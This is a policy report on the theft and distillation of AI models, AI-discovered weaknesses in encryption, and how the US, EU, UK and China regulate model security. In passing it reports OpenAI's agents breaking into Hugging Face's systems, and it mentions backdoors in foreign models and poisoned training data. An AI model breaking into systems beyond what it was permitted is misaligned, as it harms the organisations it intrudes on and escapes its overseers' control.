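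Theft reduces the lead faster than a slowdown caused by security does. One theft a year would reduce the leader's average advantage over the year by about 0.8 points. Security that slowed the leader's progress by 10 percent would reduce the advantage by about the same amount in its first year and by more in later years, so it would not be worthwhile if it prevented only one theft a year. A theft every two months would reduce the average lead from 5 points to 1.25. A 25 percent slowdown would take a full year to do that much harm, so even security that slowed progress substantially might be worthwhile for a while against a state that could steal every new model.

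These calculations cover only the size of the lead, not any harm from the stolen model. If a thief used the model to disable hospitals, a small slowdown from stricter security would seem minor by comparison. The calculations also assume that the rival's progress doesn't depend on the leader. If the rival relies on leaked techniques or distillation, stricter security would slow the rival down too.

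OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly rate at or just below SL3, which means they have not yet taken on the full expense and delay of defending against states. Even if stronger defences would benefit the country, a company has a reason to hesitate because it could lose customers to an American competitor that chose to move faster.

### The argument that US and Chinese AI depend on each other

*What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) disputes the estimate's assumption that every Chinese gain is an American loss. Sherman wrote it two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's staff had turned to a Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, when the safeguards on leading commercial models blocked their investigation. Sherman argues that a US ban on Chinese models would have deprived an American company of the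 tool it needed during an attack.

Sherman accepts that Chinese models may contain backdoors and can undercut American companies. He wants officials to judge models by how people would use them in particular situations, not just by their country of origin, and to have experienced security staff design the tests.

His example shows that a capable Chinese model can benefit Americans, but Hugging Face could use GLM-5.2 because Z.ai had published its weights. An intelligence service that stole a model to help it break into networks would have good reason to keep the model secret. His argument is therefore stronger against banning open-weight Chinese models than against protecting American models whose weights are secret.

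It also rests on one incident, whose cause American companies could fix. If they gave trusted defenders less restricted versions of their models, the next victim might not need GLM-5.2. However, an organisation can download an open-weight model in advance and run it during an attack without asking permission or sending evidence to an outside company.

### Why research results are becoming a target

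On 2 December 2026 the NSA announced that leading AI companies had told it about "recent discoveries that impact the security" of some encryption systems now in use, as quoted in Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*. The NSA said the discoveries, together with progress in quantum computing, posed a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. Sufficiently powerful quantum computers could break some widely used encryption.

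The NSA told operators of sensitive military and intelligence networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to resist attacks by both quantum and conventional computers. According to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, the NSA also advised agencies to isolate and monitor any system they could not fix immediately.

In a joint statement with CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director, the NSA said that recent advances in AI "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to encryption. On this assessment, people have no reason to assume that criminals can now read their messages. The statement does not rule out an immediate but narrow threat, or one that becomes widespread later.

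Outsiders can't judge how serious the discoveries are, because neither the companies nor the government has described them. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* quotes Filippo Valsorda, a software developer who works on cryptography, as saying that the statement was "not business as usual". An American official told The Wall Street Journal, the newspaper's source, that the warning did not concern a theoretical finding Anthropic had published two days earlier. Anthropic had described a method that quantum computers might use even against post-quantum encryption, but said nobody could use it for practical attacks yet.

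A new way to weaken an encryption system might fill only a few pages, and a thief who copied them would not need the model that discovered it. CBS News points out that hackers could steal such methods from AI companies. Limits on outgoing data would not stop a theft this small. There is some precedent for this. In 2023, according to The Cipher Brief, an intruder entered OpenAI's internal messaging system and reached details of how its AI systems were designed.

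A result like this could also stay useful much longer than a stolen model, whose general ability a rival would match in about four months. The US and the UK aim to finish moving to post-quantum encryption by the start of 2031, just over four years after the NSA's warning, and systems that miss the deadline would remain exposed.

Upgrading encryption doesn't protect information that someone has already copied. The NSA said adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read later, a practice known as "harvest now, decrypt later". Suppose a foreign service recorded an embassy's messages in 2024, and the embassy needs them to stay secret until 2040. If the service obtains a way to break the old encryption in 2032, it can read them even if the embassy upgraded in 2027. A state with a large store of recorded messages could therefore gain more from stealing a short document describing such a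 method from an AI company than from stealing the company's best model.

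## How do governments treat model theft and data compromise?

The European Union requires developers of the largest AI models to secure them against attackers. The United States has no equivalent federal law. It prosecutes people who steal from AI companies and restricts exports of AI chips, but mostly lets companies decide how well to protect their models. The United Kingdom relies on voluntary guidance. China regulates the data its AI companies handle, and denies that those companies owe their progress to American technology.

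### US policy in 2024 and 2025

In October 2024 President Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI. It directed federal agencies to identify foreign threats to American AI developers and help the developers counter them, which made theft from private AI companies a concern of the intelligence services. But the memorandum applied only to agencies, so it did not require any company to change its security.

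A Commerce Department rule of January 2025 would have bound companies directly. It required a licence to send the weights of the most powerful closed models to many countries, and covered models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A developer with 100,000 chips, each sustaining 400 trillion operations a second, would reach that total in about a month:

10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days

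The rule exempted open-weight models because anyone can already download them. It required companies to secure models they stored or trained overseas. The Cipher Brief urged the Trump administration to consider similar requirements. In May 2025, days before most companies had to comply, the administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule.

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 relied on cooperation and placed no obligation on companies. It recommended that agencies work with leading developers to protect their technology from hackers and disloyal staff and set up a centre for sharing warnings about threats.

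California's SB 53 comes closer to a binding rule. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering. Each company chooses its own level of protection, so a developer that promised only to stop criminals would not violate its framework if a foreign state stole its weights.

### The bill against distillation

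In 2026 Congress turned its attention to distillation, which US officials accused Chinese companies of using to copy American models. The main proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced on 15 April. As introduced, it defines a "model extraction attack" as taking a closed model's abilities without permission, in order to build or improve another model, by querying it in any of these ways:

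- getting around access controls, identity checks or geographical restrictions
- using false or unauthorised credentials
- breaking terms of service that forbid training other models on the answers.

The third condition makes the definition broad. A foreign company that paid for an account in its own name could still commit an attack by training on the model's answers. Officials could infer its purpose from the volume and timing of its queries, but they might mistake a busy customer for a distiller, a risk developers already face. The bill protects only American-owned models and targets only foreign attackers, so it would not cover an American company that distilled a rival's model.

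Despite its title, the bill probably would not cover the most damaging kind of theft, which is copying a model's weights from a server. Its opening statement mentions the acquisition of model weights, but the definition refers to querying. Prosecutors would have to charge a spy who copied the weights under other laws, such as those against hacking and trade secret theft.

Almost all the bill's duties would fall on federal agencies. The State Department would have 180 days to identify the attackers, the resellers who gave them access and any governments that helped. Within 210 days, the Commerce Department would have to report to Congress and publish advice on defence. The State Department would also publish a list of attackers. The president could freeze their US assets but would not have to. Developers could share evidence with the government confidentially, but the bill would not require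 them to do so or to improve their own defences.

Officials would also have to vote on adding attackers to the Entity List, a Commerce Department blacklist that restricts exports to the companies on it. In the original text, the vote is required only for attacks made after the first assessment is complete. The companies accused in 2026 would therefore have a reason to stop before then, because they could avoid the vote, though they could still face sanctions.

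The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026 by 43 votes to 0, according to The Lobby's page tracking the bill (2026), which lists no vote by the full House. The advocacy group FDD Action (2026), which supports the bill, argues that it would close a loophole that lets China get around chip export controls by distilling American models instead of training its own. This argument overstates what distillation can replace, because a distiller still needs a capable model to start from and enough chips to train and run it.

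A second, milder bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, was introduced in October. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to define distillation attacks and develop voluntary standards for preventing them. NIST would have to start working with companies within 180 days of the bill becoming law. It would also have to publish the standards within a year of completing them, but with no deadline for completing them, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*.

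Representative Pat Harrigan, a sponsor of the bipartisan bill on distillation attacks, fears that China is deliberately staying six to 12 months behind. He told Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, that China could copy American models for 5 to 10 percent of the cost and then overtake the US if the American AI market faltered. He offered no evidence that China is staying behind on purpose, and the measured gap in general ability is shorter, at about four months. Even if he is right, voluntary standards would affect China's strategy only if developers adopted them and they worked.

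### Questions about stolen weights

Congress has less information about attempts to steal weights. At the end of September 2026, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to illegally access their weights, and for details of the companies' defences. Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* reports that Khanna warned the theft of an advanced model could erase the American lead over China at the click of a button.

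Khanna's questions matter because failed attempts are missing from the public record. If the companies reported blocking hundreds of attempts, the danger would be much better established than it is now. If they reported none, that would be reassuring only if their monitoring could detect a skilled state. The second part of his request, about defences, would help Congress judge whether it could.

The companies did not have to answer because Khanna, as a member of the minority party, could not issue a subpoena. That may change in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats and outside groups plan to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, a new bipartisan House group, also plans to assess the causes of incidents in which AI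 systems malfunction or are compromised.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can already demand documents and is investigating leading AI companies. It can act against a company that misleads customers about its security. After past data breaches, it has obtained orders requiring companies to run security programmes and submit to outside audits. Such an order could improve one developer's defences without a new law. But the FTC would first have to show unfair or deceptive conduct, and a company's failure to stop a foreign intelligence service would not by itself show this.

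### What the White House accord requires

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its four commitments. Each company will monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an independent outside auditor, and make a board committee responsible for fixing any problems.

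The commitments are voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not create a common auditor or specify a single testing method. One company could therefore hire a demanding auditor and another a lenient one, and both would have met their commitments.

The accord also focuses more on what models do than on who might steal them. It commits the companies to ensuring that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which addresses incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face. The quoted commitments do not mention protecting weights, so an auditor who examined everything on the list might never check whether an employee could copy a model.

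The accord states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Until then, the strongest pressure on a signatory to comply is probably the risk to its reputation. A company that publicly broke its promise might also face a legal claim that it misled customers, but no court has decided whether the accord could support such a claim.

The accord was less demanding than some earlier proposals. In June, Trump had ordered a voluntary system in which the government would examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). In August, the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures, and lawmakers criticised its strategy as "ad-hoc", according to Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026). Secrecy can be justified for details that would help an attacker,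 but it also prevents outsiders from checking what the companies have agreed to.

On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. It has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

### Bills that could create duties for developers

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. The duty of care could cover weak security if the final law defined harm to include model theft. The draft would also override state AI laws, which could remove California's existing requirement.

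In November, Representative Lori Trahan published a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, that would set federal minimum safeguards and let states enforce laws at least as protective, according to Kasanmascheff in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. It would also expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. None of the changes that Lau and colleagues list would require developers to secure their models' weights.

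Restrictions on chips have moved faster. Since 19 November, the Commerce Department has required licences for some shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Lawmakers from both parties also want to add tighter chip controls to the annual defence bill. These measures would limit how widely China could use a stolen model but would not prevent the theft.

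Some members of Congress are also worried about Chinese models that American companies have chosen to install. In a joint report published on 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China compared these models with equipment from Huawei, a Chinese telecoms company. American networks bought Huawei equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later created a $5 billion programme to replace it. Models may be harder to remove because a programmer can download one, modify it, and build it into a product under another name.

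The congressional report recommends finding out which models American organisations run, but its recommendations are not binding. It also finds that "much of" China's apparent progress depends on abilities extracted from American models, which goes further than the public evidence on distillation. A foreign model could contain a backdoor or other hidden behaviour whether or not its abilities were extracted from American models.

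### The EU's duty to secure the largest models

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The law presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the withdrawn US export rule. The duty applies to American companies that offer such models in the EU. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

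The Act does not define "adequate", so the EU's code of practice provides some of the detail. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must name the kinds of attacker they intend to stop, including insiders and non-state external attackers. They should also record every place where they store the weights, so that they do not forget a copy.

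This minimum resembles RAND's SL3. OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly rate at or just below that level, so the code may require only modest improvements from them. The code also calls for developers to consider other attackers they expect, and a frontier developer could hardly deny expecting attacks from foreign states. But developers set their own security goals under the code, and the Commission would have to decide whether those goals were high enough.

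The code exempts a model from its security commitment once a more capable open-weight model is available. Leading open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by about four months in general ability, so the commitment could end within months of a model's release. The exemption makes sense if the only concern is that a thief would gain the model's capabilities, because they could download a more capable model instead. But a hospital that still uses the older model could be harmed if an attacker tampered with it or used a stolen copy to prepare prompt injections.

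The Commission's powers to enforce these duties took effect in August 2026, and that month it asked developers for information about security. Such a request does not accuse a company of wrongdoing, but the Commission can fine companies that supply incorrect or misleading information, which Khanna could not do.

### The UK and China

The UK has no equivalent duty for frontier models. Its code of practice for the cybersecurity of AI, published in January 2025, is voluntary and sets out 13 principles, such as keeping track of AI assets and securing the supply chain. The UK AI Security Institute tests leading models but cannot order a developer to improve its defences. In September 2024 the government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure, which gives them more official support during an emergency. The designation protects the buildings where models run more clearly than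 the weights, which a thief can take without disrupting a service.

China's rules focus more on data than on weights. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to use data and underlying models from lawful sources, and protect what users type. Any Chinese developer that used fraudulent accounts to distil an American model might therefore have broken these rules. No public enforcement case has tested this, and Chinese officials have described distillation as a neutral technique.

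The Chinese government also sees compromised data as a threat. In August 2025 its Ministry of State Security warned that poisoned training data could make AI systems produce false or harmful answers. Chinese and American officials worry about some of the same attacks but disagree about who commits them.

China's Data Security Law makes those disagreements harder to settle because it forbids organisations from giving data stored in China to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without official approval. An American court might never obtain a Chinese developer's training records, even if they would clear the company.

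China may also restrict foreign access to its most advanced models. The House Homeland Security Committee cites reports that Beijing has considered doing so. Such a policy would be hard to combine with the Chinese government's support for open-weight models, since a published model stays available abroad whatever the government decides later.

### The US-China channel on AI incidents

In September 2026, the US announced a communication channel with China for AI incidents. The channel is better suited to accidents like the Hugging Face break-in than to theft, because a Chinese intelligence service that stole an American model would have no reason to report the theft.

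The channel between the two governments could still help after a theft. Suppose a criminal group copied a model that was unusually good at hacking and began using it against banks in both countries. Each government would benefit from a warning about how the group operated. But a detailed warning could reveal how American intelligence had detected the attack, so officials might share less than the victims needed.

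### Three ways to treat a stolen model

Governments can treat a stolen model as a trade secret, as export-controlled technology, or as a critical asset that the state helps to defend. Each approach has different remedies and puts the burden on different people.

| Approach | Main remedy | Who bears the burden | Incidents it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secret | Prosecution and damages | Prosecutors or the victim, who must prove the theft | Linwei Ding's copying of Google files; a leak by an employee |
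| Export-controlled technology | Licences, blacklists and sanctions | Exporters, cloud providers and other businesses that deal with the target | Legal transfers of weights abroad; distillation by a known company |
| Critical asset | Security standards, intelligence about threats and emergency help | Developers and taxpayers | Theft by a foreign state; tampering with a widely used model |

Trade secret law works when investigators can identify the thief and bring them to court. It offers little protection against a state, because criminal charges against people in China would be difficult to enforce. It also applies after the loss, and punishing the thief does not remove the copies. Ding received less than a year in prison, which may deter some employees but is unlikely to deter a foreign intelligence service. The law does require owners to take reasonable steps to protect their secrets,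 which gives developers some reason to invest in security.

Treating distillation as espionage has been popular in Congress. In April 2026, the House committee on China called for the Commerce Department to treat distillation as industrial espionage and for the Justice Department to consider prosecutions, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. This approach still faces the difficulty that the distiller usually receives answers the developer chose to sell.

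Export controls avoid some of these problems of proof. The Commerce Department can put a company on the Entity List if it has "reasonable cause to believe" that the company threatens US security or foreign policy, a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. But thieves would not apply for export licences, so controls on model weights would mainly govern honest companies that wanted to store or run their models abroad. The controls could still require those companies to protect the copies properly.

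Blacklisting is a weak way to stop a determined developer. The US put Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, on the Entity List in January 2025. By September 2026, NIST had identified a Z.ai model as the most capable open-weight model for hacking, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. The listing may have slowed the company, but it did not stop it from making a dangerous model. Just Security reports that other listed Chinese technology companies have created new subsidiaries within weeks to continue restricted work.

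Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes an argument that a company can pass abilities it extracted through distillation to many others by publishing its weights and methods. Sanctions on that company would not reach everyone who had already downloaded the weights. The sanctions could also hurt American businesses that had built products on the company's models, and would require cloud providers to check their customers more carefully. China could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals that American manufacturers need.

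Treating models as critical assets is the only one of the three approaches that starts before a theft. It also covers tampering, such as a backdoor in a model that an intelligence agency uses. The other two approaches fit tampering less well because the developer may lose no secrets and export nothing.

None of the three is well suited to the exposure of Uber drivers' licence details or Notion users' conversations. Those losses harm people whose information a company held, so privacy and breach notification laws are more useful. Trade secret and export laws are also of little help when OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, where the main questions are whether the developer was negligent and how it tests its products.

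### The case for mandatory security standards

When a thief could use a stolen model against other people, the developer bears only part of the loss, so it may reasonably spend less on security than would be best for the country. As an invented example, suppose stronger defences cost $1 billion and reduce the chance of a theft by 10 percentage points. If a theft would cost the developer $4 billion, the defences save it an average of $400 million, so it has no commercial reason to buy them. If the same theft would cost the country $40 billion in total, the defences save the country an average of $4 billion and are well worth buying.

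A common standard would also reduce the penalty for acting first, because no American developer could gain an advantage over another by neglecting security.

One objection to a legal standard is that nobody knows exactly what it should require. RAND's experts disagreed about the higher security levels, and judging by its 2024 assessment, companies could not have complied with a law requiring SL5. A detailed list of measures could also become outdated, so that companies spent money on passing inspections while attackers used newer methods.

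This objection is stronger against writing SL5 into law than against requiring SL3, which leading developers seem able to meet. The law could leave the details to an agency that updates them. It could also require outside specialists to attack each developer's systems regularly to test the defences. Even if states sometimes succeeded, the standard could make theft slower, more expensive and easier to detect.

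Strict rules would also slow research and be harder for smaller developers to follow than for Google. If the rules applied only to models above a certain level of ability, they could spare companies whose models would be of little use to a foreign state, but they would still slow frontier developers somewhat.

### The case for state help

Even a developer that met a demanding security standard would lack some of the intelligence it needs to defend itself against a state, because it cannot intercept a foreign intelligence service's communications or learn from secret sources that someone plans to recruit one of its engineers. The Cipher Brief argues that the government should share such intelligence quickly, designate AI and advanced computing as critical infrastructure, and give one agency responsibility for helping the industry. It cites an Energy Department programme that already shares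 information about cyber threats with electricity companies.

Governments could help at little expense by clarifying how competition law applies when AI companies share security information. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun to exchange information about distillation, but legal uncertainty has limited what they share. Just Security proposes official guidance that companies may exchange narrow kinds of security information, such as signs that a group of accounts is fraudulent. US authorities issued a similar statement about cybersecurity in 2014. New guidance would need limits, because rivals could otherwise use a security meeting to discuss prices or product plans.

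More extensive help would in effect subsidise some of the world's most valuable companies. If a developer expected the government to rescue it, it might spend less on its own defences. Close cooperation could also make officials reluctant to criticise companies they had come to depend on, and this would be hard to notice if the arrangements were secret. Governments could reduce these risks by helping only developers that met a security standard and by publishing how much help each one received.

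Government agencies may also be less able to protect a model than supporters of state help assume. In November 2026 hackers breached systems used by the CIA, the FBI and the Treasury. If an agency collected descriptions of every leading developer's defences, a single breach could reveal them all to an attacker. The government can reduce this risk by inspecting the most sensitive systems at the companies' premises and keeping as few copies of the results as possible.
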